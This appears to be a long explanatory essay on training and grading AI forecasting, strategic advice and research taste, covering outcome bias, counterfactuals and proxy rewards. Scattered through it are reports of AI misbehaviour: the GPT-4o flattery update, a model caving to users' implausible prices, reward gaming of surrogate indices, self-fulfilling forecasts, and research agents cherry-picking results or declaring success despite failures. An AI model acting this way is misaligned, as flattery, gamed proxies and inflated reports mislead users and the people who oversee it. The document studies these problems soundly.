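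The Metaculus tournaments use fresh human forecasts and hide them from the bots. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95 percent interval of −4.87 to +2.37 points for the bot team's score against the Pros, which includes a tie, but nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of the ten did so in summer. The bot team still trailed the Pros, but by far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots, including the weaker ones, did worse, trailing the Pros by 12.08 points. In September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

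On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans. Many of the leading systems combine general-purpose models with elaborate research software, so their performance isn't direct evidence for training on outcomes. Their builders do use outcomes when they replay past questions to see which changes to the instructions and data would have improved the forecasts.

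### When the result takes years

A developer can avoid waiting for an outcome only if the event happened after the model's knowledge ends and before training begins. A model whose data ends in January can practise in October on questions that took at most nine months to resolve. A model with a recent cutoff has no examples for questions such as whether a road charge still has public support after ten years. Lee and colleagues suggest also using older events that the model recalls poorly, but it is hard to be sure what a model has forgotten.

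Policy advice also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some condition is met. The city wants to know what will happen to traffic if it introduces the charge, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only when its condition comes true. Even a correct one can mislead about the charge's effect, because cities that adopt a charge may already have had rising traffic or unusually good buses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what happens instead.

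Long projects also make it hard to tell which decisions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose running a road-charging scheme takes 20 decisions, from where to put the cameras to how to handle complaints, and produces one result. Training on the result alone reinforces or discourages all 20 together, so it discourages good decisions in schemes that failed. If each decision contributes equally and independently, each has a correlation of 0.22 with the result, and detecting its effect takes about 80 schemes. With 100 decisions, it takes about 400 schemes.

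Ye and colleagues let one model keep notes from one forecast date to the next, but they rewarded each forecast separately, so a note received no reward for improving later forecasts. The model with notes did no better than the one without (0.630 against 0.626). A standard remedy is to estimate the chance of success after every step and credit the step with the change. If a traffic survey raises the estimate from 40 to 55 percent, the survey is credited with 15 points. A well-trained forecaster could supply these estimates, but the model might then learn to take steps that raise the estimate without improving the real chance of success.

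### Early indicators

A developer who can't wait for an outcome can train a model on a prediction of it. Levy trained small models to match the current Polymarket price on 512 questions. A market price is also much less affected by luck than a single outcome. The trained models came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but a model that learns only from prices will struggle to become better than the market.

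Economists have a formal version of this idea, the surrogate index, for estimating the long-term effects of a policy from short-term data. They use past cases in which both early and late results are known to work out how the early ones predict the late ones. Suppose data from other cities gave this formula:

predicted five-year fall in traffic = 0.6 × three-month fall in traffic + 0.3 × three-month rise in bus use

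A city that sees traffic fall by 20 percent and bus use rise by 10 percent in three months then gets a prediction of 15 percent. This works only if the charge affects five-year traffic entirely through the early indicators, and if the relationship in the other cities still holds. Training a model to raise the index rewards it for breaking the second condition. It could recommend free bus tickets for only those three months, which would raise the index and do little for traffic five years later.

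User approval is a popular early indicator for a chatbot because ratings arrive in seconds, while the effects of advice may take months. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, because the update flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Users in the trial before release had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Approval had been a reasonable sign of a helpful answer, but it became less reliable once the model was trained to get it.

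### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Nobody has shown that training on forecasts improves a model's judgment on work like the road-charging memo. In these studies, the gains transferred from one set of forecasting questions to another. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on Metaculus questions after training on automatically generated ones, and Ye and colleagues' model improved on a second benchmark from 0.612 to 0.528 (lower is better).

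There is reason to doubt that much more carries over. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI systems win mainly because they are fast. Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The author estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour, and thinks people often use judgment because proper analysis would take them too long. If that is right, the systems may have less of an advantage where there is little to look up. The author doesn't think their flaws, such as occasional overconfidence, are insurmountable.

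Astral Codex Ten notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because historical rates are a poor guide in that field. Since developments in AI tend to move together, the yearly misses could also be one large correlated mistake. Forecasters with good records on elections and interest rates still got AI progress wrong.

Some parts of the skill probably transfer. A model whose 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time could make the memo's traffic predictions more trustworthy, and practice at predicting experimental results might help it choose research projects. Researchers could check for wider effects with a blind comparison of memos, like the one that would test Amodei's claim, using copies of one model with and without forecasting practice. They would also need a third copy trained only to be less confident, since that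 alone might account for some of any improvement.

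## How can decisions and strategic advice be judged apart from their results?

Scoring forecasts against results works because luck evens out over many questions. There are rarely enough pieces of advice for that to happen, and a sound decision can still turn out badly. If a city introduces a road charge on good advice and a recession then empties its shops, the empty shops are poor evidence against the advice. Judging a decision by how it turned out, instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time, is called outcome bias.

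### Knowing the result changes the verdict

Baron and Hershey (1988) reported the classic experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed him.

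Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too. In another experiment, ratings also depended on the result of the option not taken. A man turned down an 80 percent chance of $300 for a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won.

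In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so some of the effect may be deliberate rather than a mistake. But the 44 who thought it shouldn't also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A developer who wants experts to grade advice on its merits should therefore hide the result from them, because asking them to ignore it probably won't be enough.

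Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that the decision maker ignored a warning the judge never saw. With an AI adviser, the developer can save everything the model read, so the judge can look for such warnings and has little need to infer them from the result. When similar decisions recur, their results can also help us estimate unknown odds.

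### Do models have the same bias?

AI agents increasingly write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one, so a lucky or unlucky result can influence later decisions. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck*, using 11 models in 256 simulated situations. The agent chose between two tools for a routine job such as sending invoices. The log of past runs showed that one tool worked 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In the key condition, the agent had just used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, which could see the full log, chose a tool for the next run.

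With the lesson in memory, models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent with an irrelevant note instead. Six of the models showed a clear effect, and the analysis ruled out a large effect for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding the tool could be reasonable because it might still be broken, so not all of the 11.6 percent is bias.

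Telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the figure to 7.5 percent. An instruction that didn't depend on the outcome and allowed the answer "nothing needs to change" lowered it to 3.1 percent. Nakayashiki studied how models learn from their own good or bad luck, which isn't quite the same as how they grade someone else's decision.

The evidence on grading is older or less direct. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 as participants. According to Nakayashiki's summary, learning how an event ended affected the models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's.

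Models also diagnose a case much more accurately when they can see how it developed than when they have to work it out step by step. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested ten models on diagnosing patients. At one stage, the models were right 33.1 percent of the time when they had to choose which evidence to gather, and 73.5 percent when they could look back over the whole case with only the diagnosis hidden. A grader who reads the whole file might therefore blame a physician for missing something that was hard to see at the time.

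Some tests let the correct answer influence how they score reasoning. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) scores agents' reasoning with a grader model that receives the correct verdict along with the agent's explanation. The scores closely matched those of human experts (a correlation of 0.92), but a careful argument for the wrong verdict would probably lose marks. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers a better design for auditing clinical decisions. One pass scores the quality of each decision. A separate pass, which doesn't score quality, uses the later evidence to check whether the system invented a finding or used information that wasn't yet available.

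### Grading the decision instead of the result

Decision analysts judge a decision by its quality at the time it was made. They ask whether the decision maker considered a good set of options, gathered the information worth having, was clear about what they valued, and chose an option that followed from all this. Baron and Hershey quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

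In the heart operation example, if the five extra years apply to patients who survive, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. The operation also relieves his pain, so it looks like a good choice. But a man who badly wanted to see his daughter's wedding next month could reasonably refuse. The result doesn't make either choice better or worse.

Grading decisions this way needs far less data. In an experiment reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, participants imagined being a taxi driver with two routes to the airport. An accurate app showed that drivers arrive late 11 percent of the time on one route and 15 percent on the other. Anyone who sees these figures can grade the choice at once. Identifying the better route from late arrivals alone would take about 1,100 trips on each.

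*JustDiag!* (2026) uses two graders to evaluate systems that trace the causes of technical faults. One scores the final diagnosis, with 40 percent of the weight on correctness, 25 percent each on evidence and causal coherence, and 10 percent on actionability. The other scores the process, giving equal weight to evidence, alternatives, contradictions, traceability and uncertainty. A lucky guess might score 1 for correctness, 0.2 for evidence, 0.4 for coherence and 1 for actionability, for an outcome score of 0.65. A careful diagnosis that turns out wrong might score 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on the same criteria, for a total of 0.50. The guess gets the higher outcome score, but the careful diagnosis would almost certainly get the higher process score.

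### The risk of rewarding what sounds reasonable

A grader who can't see the result has to judge the reasoning, and may reward reasoning that only sounds good. Grader models aren't reliable enough to rule this out. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of how well models judge the work of research agents, the best overall score was 45.7 percent for judging reasoning and 54.5 percent for judging tool use. The strongest grader, GPT-5.3-Codex, dates from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that graders' biases were stronger on questions about preferences than on questions of fact, which is a concern for grading strategy memos. Evidence that rewarding good reasoning steps works outside mathematics is also limited. According to *trajectory-judge* (2026), that research trains graders on problems with checkable final answers.

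AI advice can also sound reasonable but be incoherent. BIT's participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them also saw a decoy, a clearly inferior offer that makes a similar one look better. The AI adviser pointed out that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive subscription, then called that subscription the most logical choice. Advice from this model increased the decoy's influence.

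In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), models gave confident, well-justified advice on prices, then often changed it under mild pressure. When a user suggested another price and asked "Are you sure?", Claude often adopted the user's price, even an implausible one. ChatGPT was more cautious. A grader who read only the first answer could not tell how weakly the justification supported the price.

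Developers can automatically test whether irrelevant details affect a model's advice by changing those details and asking the same question again. They can then reward advice that stays the same, without needing ground truth. But consistent advice can still be wrong, and a model trained this way could learn to ignore good objections, so the training would also need to include pushback that contains real new evidence.

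It may be best to grade the parts of a decision separately. For the road charge, the memo's traffic estimates are forecasts, which a developer can train on later outcomes. A program could check whether the recommended option follows from those estimates and the council's stated priorities, since that is mostly arithmetic. This second check matters because good estimates don't guarantee good choices. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that irrelevant cues changed models' investment recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to the statistically correct ones. A judge would still have to decide whether the memo overlooked a better option and whether it reflects what the council wants. Those questions are hard, but a polished argument can influence the grade less when the judge decides only those two.

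### One choice, one result

If the city follows the memo and traffic falls by 8 percent over the next year, nobody can observe how much it would have fallen without the charge. The same problem affects all advice, because clients either follow it or don't, and we see only the result of what they did. Baron and Hershey could tell people how the rejected gamble would have ended only because they had invented the gamble.

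Comparing clients who followed the advice with clients who didn't can make useless advice look effective if the two groups differed to begin with. Suppose a model advises firms to expand abroad, and healthy firms succeed 70 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent, whether or not they expand. If three quarters of the firms that follow the advice are healthy and only a quarter of the others are, 60 percent of the followers will succeed, compared with 40 percent of the rest, and the advice will appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

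Even when we can tell who was right, luck hides skill for a long time. Suppose one adviser is right 55 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and we want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The gap then has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. With n decisions each:

standard error of the gap = √((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n)

Setting the difference of 0.05 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives about 1,560 decisions for each adviser. A company that makes ten major strategic choices a year would need 156 years to collect them. Larger differences require fewer decisions, about 385 for 60 against 50 percent and 90 for 70 against 50 percent, but those are very large gaps for experienced advisers.

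If both advisers answered the same questions and agreed 80 percent of the time, about 620 questions would be enough. This works only if someone can find out who was right each time they disagreed, but a client can follow only one adviser.

An AI model could produce 1,560 recommendations in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to carry them out to see the results. Pooling decisions from many companies gives a larger sample, but it mixes decisions as different as mergers, price cuts and factory closures. An adviser who is right 55 percent of the time overall might be excellent on prices and terrible on mergers.

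### What can stand in for the missing comparison

Developers have several partial substitutes.

| Substitute | What it can show | Main weakness | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether access to the advice improves results on average | Slow and expensive, and it can't grade a single recommendation | Mostly evaluation; reward only for small, frequent choices with quick results |
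| Predictions of venture outcomes, registered in advance | Whether the model can tell promising ventures from poor ones | Results take years, and picking winners differs from advising them | Evaluation; reward for forecasts once results arrive |
| Past cases from after the model's training cutoff | Whether the model anticipates what happened | The record covers only the option that somebody took | Reward for forecasts, not for untried advice |
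| Simulations and war games | Which choice does better under the game's rules | The rules may be wrong | Reward in large quantities, if the rules are good |
| Agreement with experts | Whether the advice matches professional judgment | Experts share mistakes | Reward, with those mistakes included |

Randomised trials come closest to supplying the counterfactual, because people who get no advice show what would have happened to similar, advised people without it. In August 2025, BIT recruited 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned some of them to an AI adviser based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All participants were told that they had taken the better taxi route. Some then learned that they had got stuck behind a truck and that their passenger had missed the flight. This bad luck raised the share of people who switched to the worse route by 32 percentage points among those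 without AI advice, and by 10 points among those who saw the advice by default.

AI advice can reduce outcome bias in people, at least in a hypothetical scenario about a taxi. But only 70 percent of the group that saw the advice by default finished the survey, compared with 94 percent of the group without it. Those who finished with the advice may have been more patient and less prone to the bias, which would inflate the apparent benefit. When BIT removed the AI and gave people new questions on two of the other biases it tested, it found no lasting improvement.

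The researchers didn't need to wait for real results because the taxi question has a right answer, but a trial of real business advice would have to. If the advice raised the share of firms that survive three years from 50 to 55 percent, the trial would need about 1,560 firms in each group to detect the difference reliably. By the time it finished, the developer would have replaced the model several times. Trials are better suited to smaller decisions, such as which of two reminders a shop should send its customers, where thousands of results arrive within days and could serve as a training reward.

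**Registered predictions.** A model can rank new companies by their chance of success, and the developer can publish the ranking before anyone knows the results. This prevents researchers from reporting only their good guesses. Nakayashiki took a similar step with unusual care, depositing the protocol and code publicly and recording a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain after some pilot runs but before the main experiment. Few new companies succeed, so the test again needs a large sample. If 10 percent of ordinary picks succeed and 15 percent of the model's picks do, showing the difference takes about 680 picks from each group. The ranking would also give founders little of the advice they want about what their companies should do.

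When a model is tested on past cases, web searches can leak the answer, and so can the description of the case itself. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined medical benchmarks built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Models diagnosed patients much more easily from these summaries than from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. A business-school case would probably have the same flaw. An account of a failed expansion would mention the rival that ruined it and leave out others that looked equally threatening at the time.

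Case collections may also leave out firms that disappeared. In a survey reported by *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), 30 of 50 participants rated this survivorship bias as very or extremely critical to judging AI's reliability in real financial decisions. Search results that give away the outcome look easier to manage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a language model to flag them, and removing the affected forecasts didn't materially change its scores.

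Even a past case with no other flaws can't be used to grade advice that nobody followed. If a company cut its prices and the model recommends raising them, the record contains no result for the model's plan. Scoring only the cases where the model agrees with the company avoids this problem, but it leaves out the cases where the model's advice might have been better.

**Simulations and war games.** In a simulation, researchers can run the same situation with each choice and compare the outcomes. They also know the true odds, which is how researchers in the investment study could tell that models were choosing badly. Simulations can also test for other specific faults. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) adapts a two-stage investment task from 1976 to test whether models keep putting money into a decision after evidence has turned against it.

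A simulator can also score millions of recommendations, which makes it both the most promising of these substitutes as a source of reward and the easiest to exploit. For example, a model trained on a traffic simulator with no side streets could learn to recommend tolls on every main road, because the simulated drivers can't divert onto side streets. Strategy is harder to simulate than traffic because rivals respond. Someone must decide how a competitor would react to a price cut, and that may be the judgment the client wanted help with. A language model could play the competitor, but it may share the adviser's blind spots. War games use people to play the rivals and umpires to decide what happens, but they are usually too slow to run often.

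A panel of experts is the quickest substitute for results, though experts can share the same errors or disagree, as described earlier. Outcome bias is another reason to collect their verdicts before the results are known.

### When advice changes what it predicts

Good advice is difficult to score because it is meant to change what happens. Suppose the memo gives a 60 percent chance that the charge will drive customers away from the city's shops. The council responds with free loading bays and cheaper buses, and the shops do fine. The forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.36, while one that understated the risk at 30 percent would have received only 0.09. A model trained on such scores would learn to give fewer useful warnings.

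Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose investors use a model's forecast of a new company's chance of success to decide how much to fund it, and that funding makes the actual chance 0.2 + 0.6 × the forecast.

| Forecast of success | Chance of success after investors react | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The 50 percent forecast is the only accurate one, and it gets the worst score. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Here the forecast does affect the event, so the model scores better with an extreme forecast in either direction, and it can improve its score as easily by helping a company as by ruining it.

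Training on past events doesn't create this incentive, because a new forecast can't change an old result. The incentive appears when developers train on live advice that people act on. They can avoid it by keeping the forecasts sealed until the results are in, but nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so this tests the model's foresight and not the value of following its advice. They can also have the model give a separate forecast for each option, such as the charge with and without the loading bays. The council then still gets the warning, and the model isn't penalized for giving it. As with any conditional forecast, though, the forecast for the rejected option is never scored.

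## What signal is there for research judgment?

Researchers can often repeat an experiment, whereas a company usually gets only one result from a strategic choice. Researchers have also published millions of papers that developers can train on, but these papers mostly show what researchers chose to do and provide little evidence of whether they chose well.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. A transport researcher studying road charges uses it to choose a question, such as whether charges hurt small shops, and to design a test, perhaps comparing shops' takings on either side of the charging boundary. If takings are 3 percent lower inside the boundary, she has to judge whether the gap is real or noise. She also has to judge when to give up, because the data may never settle the question.

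| Part of the work | What a developer could score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Citations to the finished paper | Good questions that nobody pursued |
| Designing the test | How many of an expert's criteria the plan meets, or how fast the experiments raise a benchmark score | Good designs that the criteria don't mention, and questions without a benchmark |
| Reading the result | Whether the finding holds up on new data | Whether the finding matters |
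| Knowing when to stop | Time and money spent before reaching a given result | What an abandoned project would have found |

### Citations and acceptance

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat citations as a community's judgment of an idea. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. A model reads both titles and abstracts, predicts which paper got more citations, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

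The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 30-billion-parameter model at picking the right paper from a pair. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
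| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, trained the same way, to reward a model for proposing follow-up ideas. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5 percent of the time. But a model trained with the same judge before the judge had seen any citation data won 73.0 percent of the time, so citations explain only a small part of the gain.

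Nobody carried out these ideas, and ideas can look much better on paper than they turn out to be. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective before the work (6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas). Afterwards the model's ideas scored lower (4.13 against 4.78), though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A reward based on how promising an idea sounds would have favoured the group that scored lower in practice.

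Citation counts also reflect fame and fashion. Tong and colleagues' judge never sees the authors' names, and it still improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. So neither an author's fame nor a popular topic explains the whole gain. But training on citations also made the model better at predicting online attention, which suggests that it partly learned what gets noticed. A model rewarded this way may keep proposing work on topics that are already popular. Judging human researchers by citations has long had a related problem, because it can encourage them to publish as much as possible. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposes a measure that balances the impact of a researcher's papers against how many they publish.

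Acceptance is another possible label. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training on where papers appeared and how prestigious the journals were, and reports that leading models without this training judge papers at close to chance. This label is noisy, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and a model trained on it would also learn a field's consistent preference for certain methods or topics.

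Citations and acceptance record which research a community chose, and that isn't necessarily the research most worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI agents anticipate the research that people go on to do, makes this distinction explicitly. A proposal that matches nothing in the later literature could be a good direction that everyone missed. But in a blind comparison, experts judged the agents' unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so different preferences probably don't explain the whole gap between agents and human researchers.

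### Rubrics drawn from published papers

A published paper also contains a research plan that somebody carried out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read papers and extract a research goal from each, along with ten criteria that a good plan for that goal should meet. The model being trained writes a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the same model grades the plan against the criteria. The grader counts a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

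reward = criteria met / total criteria − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

A plan that meets seven of ten criteria scores 0.7, or −0.3 if it is longer than 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments.

Goel and colleagues tested the method with 25 machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons and gave it an average of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. They found the trained model's plans sounder 72.5 percent of the time but more feasible only 36.4 percent of the time. The length limit stopped the plans from growing longer, but they still became more complicated. The grader often failed to detect wasted effort, and after about 120 training steps the scores it gave kept rising while those given by a stronger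 model stopped improving, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

This is better evidence than most studies of rubric rewards provide, because human experts made the comparisons. The experts still had to guess which plan would work, since nobody ran the experiments. People also still choose the research questions under this method, because every goal comes from a finished paper.

A rubric taken from a paper can also reward a plan for resembling the paper. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that models read before using software tools, with a method that keeps updating the instructions based on models' experience with the tools. One criterion also requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools. That was presumably the paper's method, and a plan with a different but sound method would lose marks.

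Papers also leave out much of the judgment that went into them. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature*, and eleven of the papers didn't specify a unique path from the data to the result. Failed attempts are even harder to find, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models trained on the published record inherit its bias towards success. A rubric drawn from that record can't teach a model to avoid a dead end that the papers never mention, or to recognise when to abandon one.

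*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses later evidence to improve the rubric for judging research proposals. A teacher model is given the research outcomes and checks a student model's judgments of the original proposals for mistakes. If the student rated a proposal as novel based on an unsupported claim, the teacher can tighten the rubric's requirement for evidence. A filter rejects any revision that reveals the outcome, and the student never sees the later evidence. The revised rubric can therefore be used to judge new proposals whose outcomes are not yet known.

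### Predicting results before anyone knows them

Predicting an experiment's result is a form of forecasting, so a developer can score it with a proper scoring rule. The main difficulty is that somebody has to run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system on 33 unpublished ideas that expert researchers had carried out. For each idea, the system had to say whether the new method or an existing one would perform better. It was right on 21 of them (63.6 percent), and coin flips would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Experts spent about 3,600 hours running all 35 ideas in the original set, an average of 103 hours each, which is far too much work for most training.

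Good researchers also know which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested human experts and models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experts answered about 5 percent of questions correctly when they considered the result unpredictable, and about 80 percent when they considered it most predictable. The models' judgments of predictability weren't a reliable guide to their accuracy. That is a serious weakness in a research assistant, because the point of predicting results is to decide which experiments to skip.

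If developers reward a model for accurate predictions and also let it choose the experiments, it would score best by proposing experiments whose results are nearly certain, which teach researchers little. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success and about 0.01 for one with a 99 percent chance. Developers can avoid this incentive by having the model forecast experiments that somebody else chose.

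Rewarding success has a different problem, because an idea that fails may still have been worth trying. Suppose one idea has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 hours of work, another has a 90 percent chance of saving 30 hours, and each takes 20 hours to test. After subtracting the testing time, the risky idea saves 80 hours on average and the safe one saves 7. But if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the safe idea gets nine times as much reward on average. Rewarding the hours saved would favor the risky idea on average, but the signal would be very noisy because it would come from a few rare successes.

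*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can choose well among their own ideas. Six recent models each read seven new papers on language processing, working alone or as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results.

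The judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent wrote down first. The agents' forecasts were better than a base rate, but no more accurate than those of a copy of the same model that had done none of the research.

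Kanke's results also show how easily a success threshold can mislead. Four of the agents or teams tested essentially the same idea and found evidence for it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. If developers rewarded passing, the models would learn to set low thresholds.

### Gains on a benchmark

The signal is much better when the question is fixed and a program can score the answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model describes each experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model sees its score on one set of data, but its final grade comes from another, hidden set. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

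A model's multiplier compares how much computing a human expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The human standard was the best of at least two experts' attempts on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have improved much more slowly.

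On these tasks, the best model already designs experiments and learns from them more efficiently than good human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn chose these tasks because they give quick feedback and are easy to verify. The model doesn't have to choose the question, and it can tell from the score whether an experiment worked.

Benchmark gains are also easy to misread when an agent can choose what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI research systems for four faults: choosing an unsuitable benchmark, letting test data leak into training, misusing a metric, and selecting results after seeing them. They found several of these faults. Selecting results after seeing them can make useless changes look like improvements. If an agent tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each measurement has a standard error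 of one point, the best change will look about 1.9 points better on average. Scoring the chosen change once on hidden data, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, removes this bias.

### How AI researchers do now

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case, in which the agent gets a question but no score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting data unlike a model's training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

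The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken machines and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and close to their own first approaches, but that the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow.

The agents mostly went wrong after the first ideas. On the personas question, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring several methods but settled on one after five hours. On the detector question, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

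AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might work as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study is still very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The core team acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to submit a paper, so the test can't show whether they would have sensibly given up if allowed. Stronger models have come out since.

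Other agents have made the opposite mistake when reading results, declaring success despite obvious failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports this tendency from four attempts to produce a paper automatically, three of which failed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses agents in its own research. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

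Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates are weak evidence about open-ended work, where the outcome is often uncertain.

### Doing without taste

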